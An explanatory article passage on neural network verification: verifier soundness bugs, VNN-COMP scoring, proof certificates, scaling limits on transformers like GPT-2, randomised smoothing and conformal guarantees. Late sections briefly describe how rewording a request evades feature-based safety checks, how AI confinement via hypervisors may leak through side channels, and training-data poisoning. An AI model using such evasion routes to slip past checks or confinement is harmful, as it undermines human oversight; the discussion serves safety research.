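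SoundnessBench avoids this problem because Zhou and colleagues planted known counterexamples in its networks, each near the edge of the box. Training a network to withstand attacks everywhere else was difficult because correcting it for one perturbation often made it fail on an earlier one. They therefore trained it on perturbations from the latest 300 passes at once. In two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs the network classifies correctly, which helps explain why attacks miss them. Half of the original instances contain no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

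Three verifiers gave false proofs in the test. The table shows how many of the planted counterexamples each tool wrongly ruled out. None of the tools gave a false proof on the other networks.

| Verifier | Average pooling | Tanh | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted counterexamples | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, neuron splits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, input splits | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
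| NeuralSAT, input splits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | unsupported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | unsupported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces its contents with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, which was not the case in these networks. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown, though its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the solver Gurobi.

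Passing the test doesn't show that a verifier is free of bugs, because it may have timed out before giving a wrong answer. On the simplest convolutional networks, for example, PyRAT proved only 25% of the instances without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%, so PyRAT had fewer chances to make a mistake.

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, is built from random 3-SAT formulas, 50 known to have a solution and 50 known to have none. Each formula has 2 to 100 variables and is encoded in a network with one hidden layer, as in the NP-completeness proof. The network's first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula, and its second becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has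 a solution. The formulas without a solution therefore provide properties that are known to be true, which SoundnessBench lacks.

Verifiers can also test themselves. According to its developers, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it has computed. A single value outside those bounds reveals an error.

### How the competition checks counterexamples

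Counterexamples also depend on rounding, because an input may violate the property in the verifier's arithmetic but not when other software runs the network. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct.

If the two-neuron network has a constant of 2.00005, its margin is 2.00005 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). For inputs between −1 and 1, the smallest margin is 0.00005, so the property holds. But if a tolerance of 0.0001 lets x1 rise to 1.0001, the margin falls to −0.00015. One tool could prove the original property, another could submit this input as a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules.

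In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and, as Ladner and colleagues explain, distinguish two kinds of valid counterexample:

- If the input and the computed output both meet the specification exactly, the counterexample earns full points and shows that any tool reporting a proof is wrong.
- If the input meets it exactly but the output only to within 10⁻⁴, the counterexample also earns full points, but it doesn't count against tools that report a proof.

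In the example, the input x1 = 1 belongs to the second kind, because its margin of 0.00005 is within 10⁻⁴ of zero. Two contradictory answers can therefore still earn points, but a tool can no longer refute a true property with an input outside the box. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is inexact, while many verifiers assume real arithmetic. The rule makes verdicts on borderline cases reproducible, but they still depend on the software.

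### Wrong answers in 2026

The competition report gives one figure per tool for the regular track, which combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
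| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v are not on the list, so the organisers recorded no such errors for them.

A tool can have a high error count without giving false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, while most other tools found between 700 and 1,200, so many of its 955 errors were probably correct verdicts with corrupted counterexamples.

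The combined figure also doesn't show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 errors were false proofs and how many were counterexamples that failed the check. The stricter rule may have contributed to the errors. Ladner and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists, so its developers may not have adapted it to the rule.

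A low error count is not evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer states that this is unsound, because a counterexample may lie between the samples. The competition nevertheless credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors.

A false proof counts as an error only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. Since a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, guessing "holds" gains points on average whenever the chance of being refuted is below 1 in 16. That chance can be low on hard instances, where attacks rarely succeed.

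The same rule weakens the two benchmarks with known answers, SoundnessBench (60 instances on two networks) and SAT ReLU (100 instances), which were both in the regular track in 2026. PyRAT and Vibecheck entered both without a recorded error, and α,β-CROWN had at most one recorded error across the two. But a false proof on SoundnessBench would have earned 10 points if no other tool had found the planted counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the known answers as ground truth.

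### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check. A user can then trust the result even if the verifier has bugs, as long as the checker has none. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes certificates for verifiers based on the simplex method. Each certificate has the shape of the search tree, with each inner node recording a split and each leaf containing a proof that no counterexample satisfies all the splits above it.

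The proof at a leaf can be a short list of multipliers. In the two-neuron network with the original constant of 2.5, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5, where h1 and h2 are the ReLU outputs. At the leaf where both neurons are active, the certificate multiplies four constraints by 1, 1, 1 and 2 and adds them up:

```
1 × ( h1 + h2       ≥  2.5 )
1 × ( x1 + x2 − h1  =  0   )
1 × ( x1 − x2 − h2  =  0   )
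2 × ( −x1           ≥ −1   )
─────────────────────────────
      0             ≥  0.5
```

All variables cancel, and the last line is false, so no input meets all four constraints. Finding the multipliers requires a solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a small program can do with exact fractions. The checker must also confirm that each constraint belongs to the problem and that each split covers both signs of a neuron.

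Some constraints in a real proof, such as the triangles, depend on bounds that the verifier tightened during the search. The certificate therefore also contains lemmas, each with its own proof. A lemma is an intermediate statement that holds at one node and all nodes below it.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now includes this mechanism, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker is part of Marabou itself. A separate checker would be more independent, and developers could formally verify it too if they wrote it in a functional programming language.

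A counterexample is a single input, but a certificate that a property holds can grow as large as the search tree. On the Base network with 3,172 ReLUs, β-CROWN bounded an average of about 208,000 subproblems per property. Roughly half of these are leaves, so a certificate that stored one 8-byte number per ReLU for each leaf would take up about 2.6 gigabytes. Better encoding could shrink it, but under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no format keeps certificates short for every true property.

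*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work by proving the property on a smaller network first. For example, if x is never negative, 2·ReLU(x) is at least as large as ReLU(0.9x) + ReLU(x), so one neuron can safely replace two when a larger sum lowers the margin. The certificate then consists of a proof that the property holds for the smaller network and a proof that this implies the property for the original. If the property fails on the smaller network, the algorithm refines that network and tries again. The algorithm produces the certificate only after it has found a version on which the property holds, so any verifier can carry out the search.

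Competitors don't yet have to submit certificates. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal and cite growing research, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. Requiring certificates now would probably exclude most tools because, according to Zhou and colleagues, existing methods for producing them are tied to particular verifiers. Even a certificate checked in exact arithmetic wouldn't rule out the third source of error, because it proves the property for the network as written in the file, not for the rounded computation on the user's hardware.

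## Where scaling stops

A checkable certificate would settle most doubts about a verifier's answer, but on larger networks the verifier often runs out of time or memory before it produces one. More computing power helps with some of the causes but hardly at all with others, and it doesn't help with properties that nobody can write down.

### More splits at larger radii

Each unstable neuron that the verifier has to split can double the number of subproblems, and a larger perturbation radius makes more neurons unstable. A first-layer neuron is unstable if its pre-activation at the centre of the box is closer to zero than the largest change the box allows, which is proportional to the radius. If the pre-activations are evenly spread around zero, doubling the radius doubles the number of unstable neurons from k to 2k, and the number of possible sign patterns grows from 2ᵏ to 2²ᵏ. For k = 20,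 this is an increase from about a million patterns to about a trillion.

Most searches stay far below this worst case, but the time they take still rises steeply. At one input point of an ACAS Xu network, a tenfold increase in the radius made Reluplex's proof take about 2,400 times as long.

Each additional level of a full tree doubles the number of subproblems, so a thousand GPUs sharing the work reach only about ten levels deeper than one GPU in the same time.

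### Looser bounds in deeper networks

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured how quickly interval arithmetic loosens bounds. They compared ordinary CROWN with a version that used interval arithmetic for some intermediate-layer bounds. They tested both on three MNIST classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, at a radius of 0.02.

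| Network | Largest loss in a lower bound |
|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 0.00000006 |
| 256 × 4 | 5.64 |
| 256 × 6 | 792 |

The loss was 140 times larger for the third network than for the second, a factor of about 12 per layer. The three networks have different weights, so this rate is only a rough guide.

CROWN avoids much of this loss, but its bounds also loosen from layer to layer, so verification needs more splits. However, β-CROWN quickly settled every property of the standard benchmark's Deep network, so depth alone doesn't make a property hard to verify.

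### Running out of memory

A backward pass stores the coefficients that express one layer's neurons in terms of another's. For the first two layers of VGG-16, which have 3.2 million neurons each, a full matrix of these coefficients would take about 41 terabytes. Most of the entries are zero in a convolutional network, so a verifier can store just the small nonzero patches, but the patches grow as the pass crosses more layers.

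Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether two techniques from the training of large models could spread this load over two GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores half of a layer's matrices and does half the computation. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, computing exact intermediate-layer bounds this way would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Their program uses interval arithmetic for these bounds instead, which caused the losses in the table above.

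The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. Just before computing a layer, each GPU collects the missing half of that layer's weights, then deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical. The table shows the peak memory in megabytes.

| Task | One GPU | Two GPUs, each |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3,800 | 2,527 |
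| CROWN, 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14,759 | 9,782 |
| CROWN, 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16,726 | 10,232 |
| Branch and bound, MNIST network, batches of 512 | 212 | 216 |
| Branch and bound, MNIST network, batches of 4,096 | 1,537 | 1,541 |
| Tuned slopes, larger CIFAR-100 ResNet | 4,611 | 4,642 |

With CROWN alone, sharding reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. With branch and bound or tuned slopes, it saved no memory, because the slopes α take up far more space than the weights. Each subproblem needs its own slopes, so they take up about 1.5 gigabytes in the larger batches, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the MNIST network's weights. An early run seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for sharding, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin then noticed that the two versions were processing different workloads.

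The two MNIST rows imply that each additional subproblem in a batch takes about 0.37 megabytes of memory. At that rate, a GPU with 24 gigabytes could hold about 65,000 subproblems for this network, which is one of the smallest in use. Transformers need far more memory. A vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights required about a gigabyte for a search with just 78 subproblems.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. That would make room for larger networks and batches, but it would not reduce the number of subproblems the search has to process.

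### Longer time limits and early stopping

The 2,994 runs that timed out on the networks of the certified-training benchmark took 832 hours, almost five weeks of computing, and produced no result. With ten times as long, a search through a full tree gets only three or four levels deeper.

Kaulen, König and Hoos proposed in 2025 to predict, from features of the search so far, whether a run will finish in the time it has left, and to stop it early if it won't. Stopping can't cause a false proof, because the instance stays unknown, but a wrong prediction can end a run that would have produced a proof. The time saved can go to other instances, but stopping early doesn't make the hard ones easier to verify.

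Better settings can also save time. A verifier needs a batch size, a number of gradient steps and a splitting rule, and the best choices differ between networks. König, Hoos and van Rijn used automatic configuration in 2022 to tune the mixed-integer solvers inside verifiers. NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that their tool needs no tuning for any benchmark. A good configuration can solve an instance that would otherwise narrowly miss the time limit, but it doesn't stop the search tree from doubling with each level of splits.

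### What attention adds

Current language models are transformers that process embeddings of tokens, which are words or parts of words, instead of image patches. An attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token and combines them as follows:

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,  sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ),  oᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Here d is the length of each query and key. These are the same relevance scores, weights and averages as in a vision transformer. The second step, softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

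*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives the products qᵢ · kⱼ as an example of what makes transformers so hard to verify. Both factors depend on the input, and a method that bounds them separately doesn't account for how their changes cancel. Suppose q = 1 + rt and k = 1 − rt, with t between −1 and 1. The product is 1 − r²t², which lies between 1 − r² and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from (1 − r)² to (1 + r)². For r = 0.1, this range is 0.4 wide, while the true range is 0.01 wide.

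Making the box smaller gives limited help because halving its radius r only halves the width of the interval, while the width of the true range falls by a factor of four. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes interval bounds on attention as accurate to first order, meaning their error shrinks in proportion to the radius. It also notes that nobody has established such a rate for linear bound propagation or zonotopes on transformers.

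*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) handles the products with linear bounds that have adjustable parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps each product as a polynomial, so that rt and −rt cancel exactly in the example above. But multiplying two 128-term expressions gives 16,384 terms, so the program has to merge the small terms into a looser error term.

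A verifier's bounds on softmax are less accurate if it bounds each weight separately. Suppose the attention weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.1 and 0.3. From these ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But the weights add up to 1, so if the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.1, the second is at most 0.4. The first token therefore always gets the largest weight. Zhang, Huang and colleagues add the constraint that the weights sum to 1 to their bounds.

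The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, computes about 76 million of them for the longest text it accepts, which is 1,024 tokens.

### How far verification of language models has come

Zhang, Huang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. To their knowledge, nobody had reported end-to-end verification of a model this size before. Much of their work concerns the inside of the model, such as whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when every number in the embeddings may change by up to ε.

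One test covered two first-layer heads that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words, using 60 sentences with a repeated name. For one head, verification certified the expected behavior on all 60 sentences at a perturbation radius of ε = 0.0005 and on 95% at 0.001, but failed at 0.002. For the other head, it certified only 1.7% of the sentences at the smallest radius, and the head behaved as expected on only 36 of the 60 unmodified sentences.

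These first-layer results follow from closed formulas. The end-to-end results are weaker. For these, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds a remainder to cover the error. The program estimates this remainder from samples and, for GPT-2, doubles it for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. But the error could be larger between the samples, so these certificates are not proofs in the sense used for α,β-CROWN. Zhang, Huang and colleagues have a formula for a remainder that is guaranteed to cover the error, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

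The method certified 41.1% of cases on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), while attacks failed in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

The boxes are also tiny. According to Zhang, Huang and colleagues, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The box around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so a proof covers small numerical disturbances but does not cover changing even one word.

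Robustness to changed words is a much stronger requirement. *S-GBT* (2026) defines it for text classifiers by giving each word a set of nearby words that may replace it. If each of 20 words has eight substitutes, this definition covers 9²⁰ sentences, or about 12 quintillion. A verifier can enclose them all in one region of embeddings, but the region must extend from each word to all its substitutes.

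Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a complete language model, so they verify properties of GPT-2 one layer at a time. Because they can't compute every value that could reach a given layer, they build each layer's input region from the values that perturbed sentences produced there. The proof for a layer is valid for that region, but the region may not contain every value that a permitted sentence could produce.

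Both GPT-2 models are small by current standards. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Leading developers generally don't publish the sizes of their largest proprietary models, so an exact comparison with today's systems isn't possible.

### Randomised smoothing

Some methods keep working on large networks because they use only the network's outputs. Randomised smoothing, for example, runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common prediction. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

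Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p > ½, then the vote has the same winner for every image within the distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The user can't compute p exactly and estimates a lower limit from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which gave a guarantee with 99.9% confidence.

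The method works on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Complete verifiers are far from able to handle ImageNet when all pixels may change. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at R = 0.5. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying the image.

These percentages aren't comparable with those for boxes because R is the straight-line distance between two images. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0013, a third of one brightness step. The corners of a box with a radius of 1/255 lie at a distance of about 1.5, well outside the certified region. The guarantee also applies only to the noisy vote, so the original network may still misclassify an image that the vote gets right.

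Researchers are now extending smoothing to language models. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts it to the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods go further and give up the guarantee for every input. Suppose a user draws 999 random inputs from a box and the smallest margin among them is 0.2. If the user draws one more input in the same way, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the smallest margin. The probability that the new input's margin is below 0.2 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This reasoning does not depend on the network's size or structure.

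NNV includes a method that scales better to larger networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees, its developers write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The two-neuron network shows how much weaker a probabilistic guarantee is. With the constant 1.9, its margin is negative on about 2.6% of the box, along the edge x1 = 1. A random input therefore has a positive margin with a probability of at least 97%, but the network isn't robust. An attacker can deliberately choose an input along that edge.

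The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. As the data changed over time, the share of conformal predictions that included the correct answer fell from 88.6% to 81.1%.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Which inputs | Chance of error |
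|---|---|---|---|
| Sound verification | the property, for the network itself | every input in the box | none, apart from bugs and rounding |
| Randomised smoothing | the predicted class, for a vote over noisy copies | every input within distance R | small, from sampling |
| Conformal methods | a limit on the output | a new input drawn like the earlier ones | chosen in advance, but higher if the data change |

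### Properties nobody can write down

All these methods need a precisely defined property to check. For ACAS Xu, engineers could use distances, angles and speeds to define when the system must not report "clear of conflict". Nobody has a comparable formula for separating harmful advice from harmless advice. The same sentence about a chemical can be a safety warning in one conversation and an instruction in another.

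One could train a second network to recognise harmful text and verify the two together, much as one competition benchmark feeds an image generator's output to a digit classifier. The proof would show only that the second network never classifies the first network's output as harmful, so it would not rule out kinds of harm that the second network misses. Deception is even harder to specify, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the system represents as true and what the listener will conclude, and neither is part of the output.

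A local proof also covers only inputs near one prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Someone who wants harmful advice can phrase the request so that it is far from every prompt the developers verified.

Even the neighborhood of a single prompt is hard to define. Casadio (2024), in *NLP Verification*, calls the difference between a region of embeddings and the meanings it should represent the "embedding gap". The boxes in the safeNLP benchmark are examples of such regions.

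Robustness may be the wrong requirement for a system that writes text. A classifier should give the same answer after a small change, but a language model can often start a reply with a different word and be just as helpful. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes this point about attacks that tamper with training data. An existing defence trains separate models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote on the next token. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it reduces the winning token's lead by at most two votes. A token that leads by 2k + 1 votes therefore still wins after any k changes.

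This certifies that the token stays the same, although most other tokens would have been harmless and each choice alters the probabilities of all later ones. The paper's own method instead certifies that an attacker can't force a particular harmful output. That is closer to what users need, but someone still has to specify which outputs are harmful.

### The debate over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless see proofs as the best route to safe advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that only systems with proofs of safety will remain controllable once they are more capable than people. The 2024 proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system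 meets the specification according to the world model.

Neither proposal depends on running branch and bound over an entire language model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an AI system could write ordinary software together with a proof that the software is safe. A small program can check such a proof, however large the system that found it, so the memory limits of neural network verifiers are not an objection to this part of the argument. AI systems have also become much better at writing machine-checkable proofs since 2023, which strengthens it.

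They also hope to extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into code that is easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff's results are relevant to an early step of that plan, because they studied replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model with features that people can label. In one of their examples, the features for a request describe growing a pathogen. After a minor change of wording, they describe workplace culture, so a safety check based on the features would let the request pass.

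In one type of replacement network for GPT-2, the lists of the 20 strongest features before and after swapping a single word for a synonym had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. Retraining with verification in mind lowered the proven limit on the difference between GPT-2 and its replacement by about 90% at one layer, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to persist. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps. These results don't rule out the plan, but the extracted description is currently a weak basis for a proof about the original model.

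Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so a proof of safety in the physical world is only as reliable as the model of that world. He argues that for the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or the manipulation of whole societies, no sufficiently detailed model exists and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He adds that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that someone built the machine correctly or that nobody has altered it since, so inspections would have to continue indefinitely.

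Dalrymple and colleagues ask for somewhat less than Dickson's objection assumes. Their guarantees hold only relative to the world model and can be upper limits on the probability of harm. Engineers already work this way when they design a bridge for a heavier load than they expect, without modelling every vehicle. But this defence is strongest where people understand the dangers well. An engineer can overestimate the weight of traffic, but it is much less clear what a cautious overestimate of a chatbot's influence on its users would be.

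Some supporters of formal methods have since turned to the narrower goal of proving properties of the software that surrounds an AI system. One candidate is the hypervisor, the program that isolates virtual machines from one another. The company BlueRock has released the specification and proofs for one called NOVA. Such software has a precise specification, and its proof doesn't depend on the size of the AI model. A verified hypervisor can help confine an AI system, but the proof may not cover leaks through side channels such as timing, and it doesn't cover harmful advice that reaches a user through a permitted channel.
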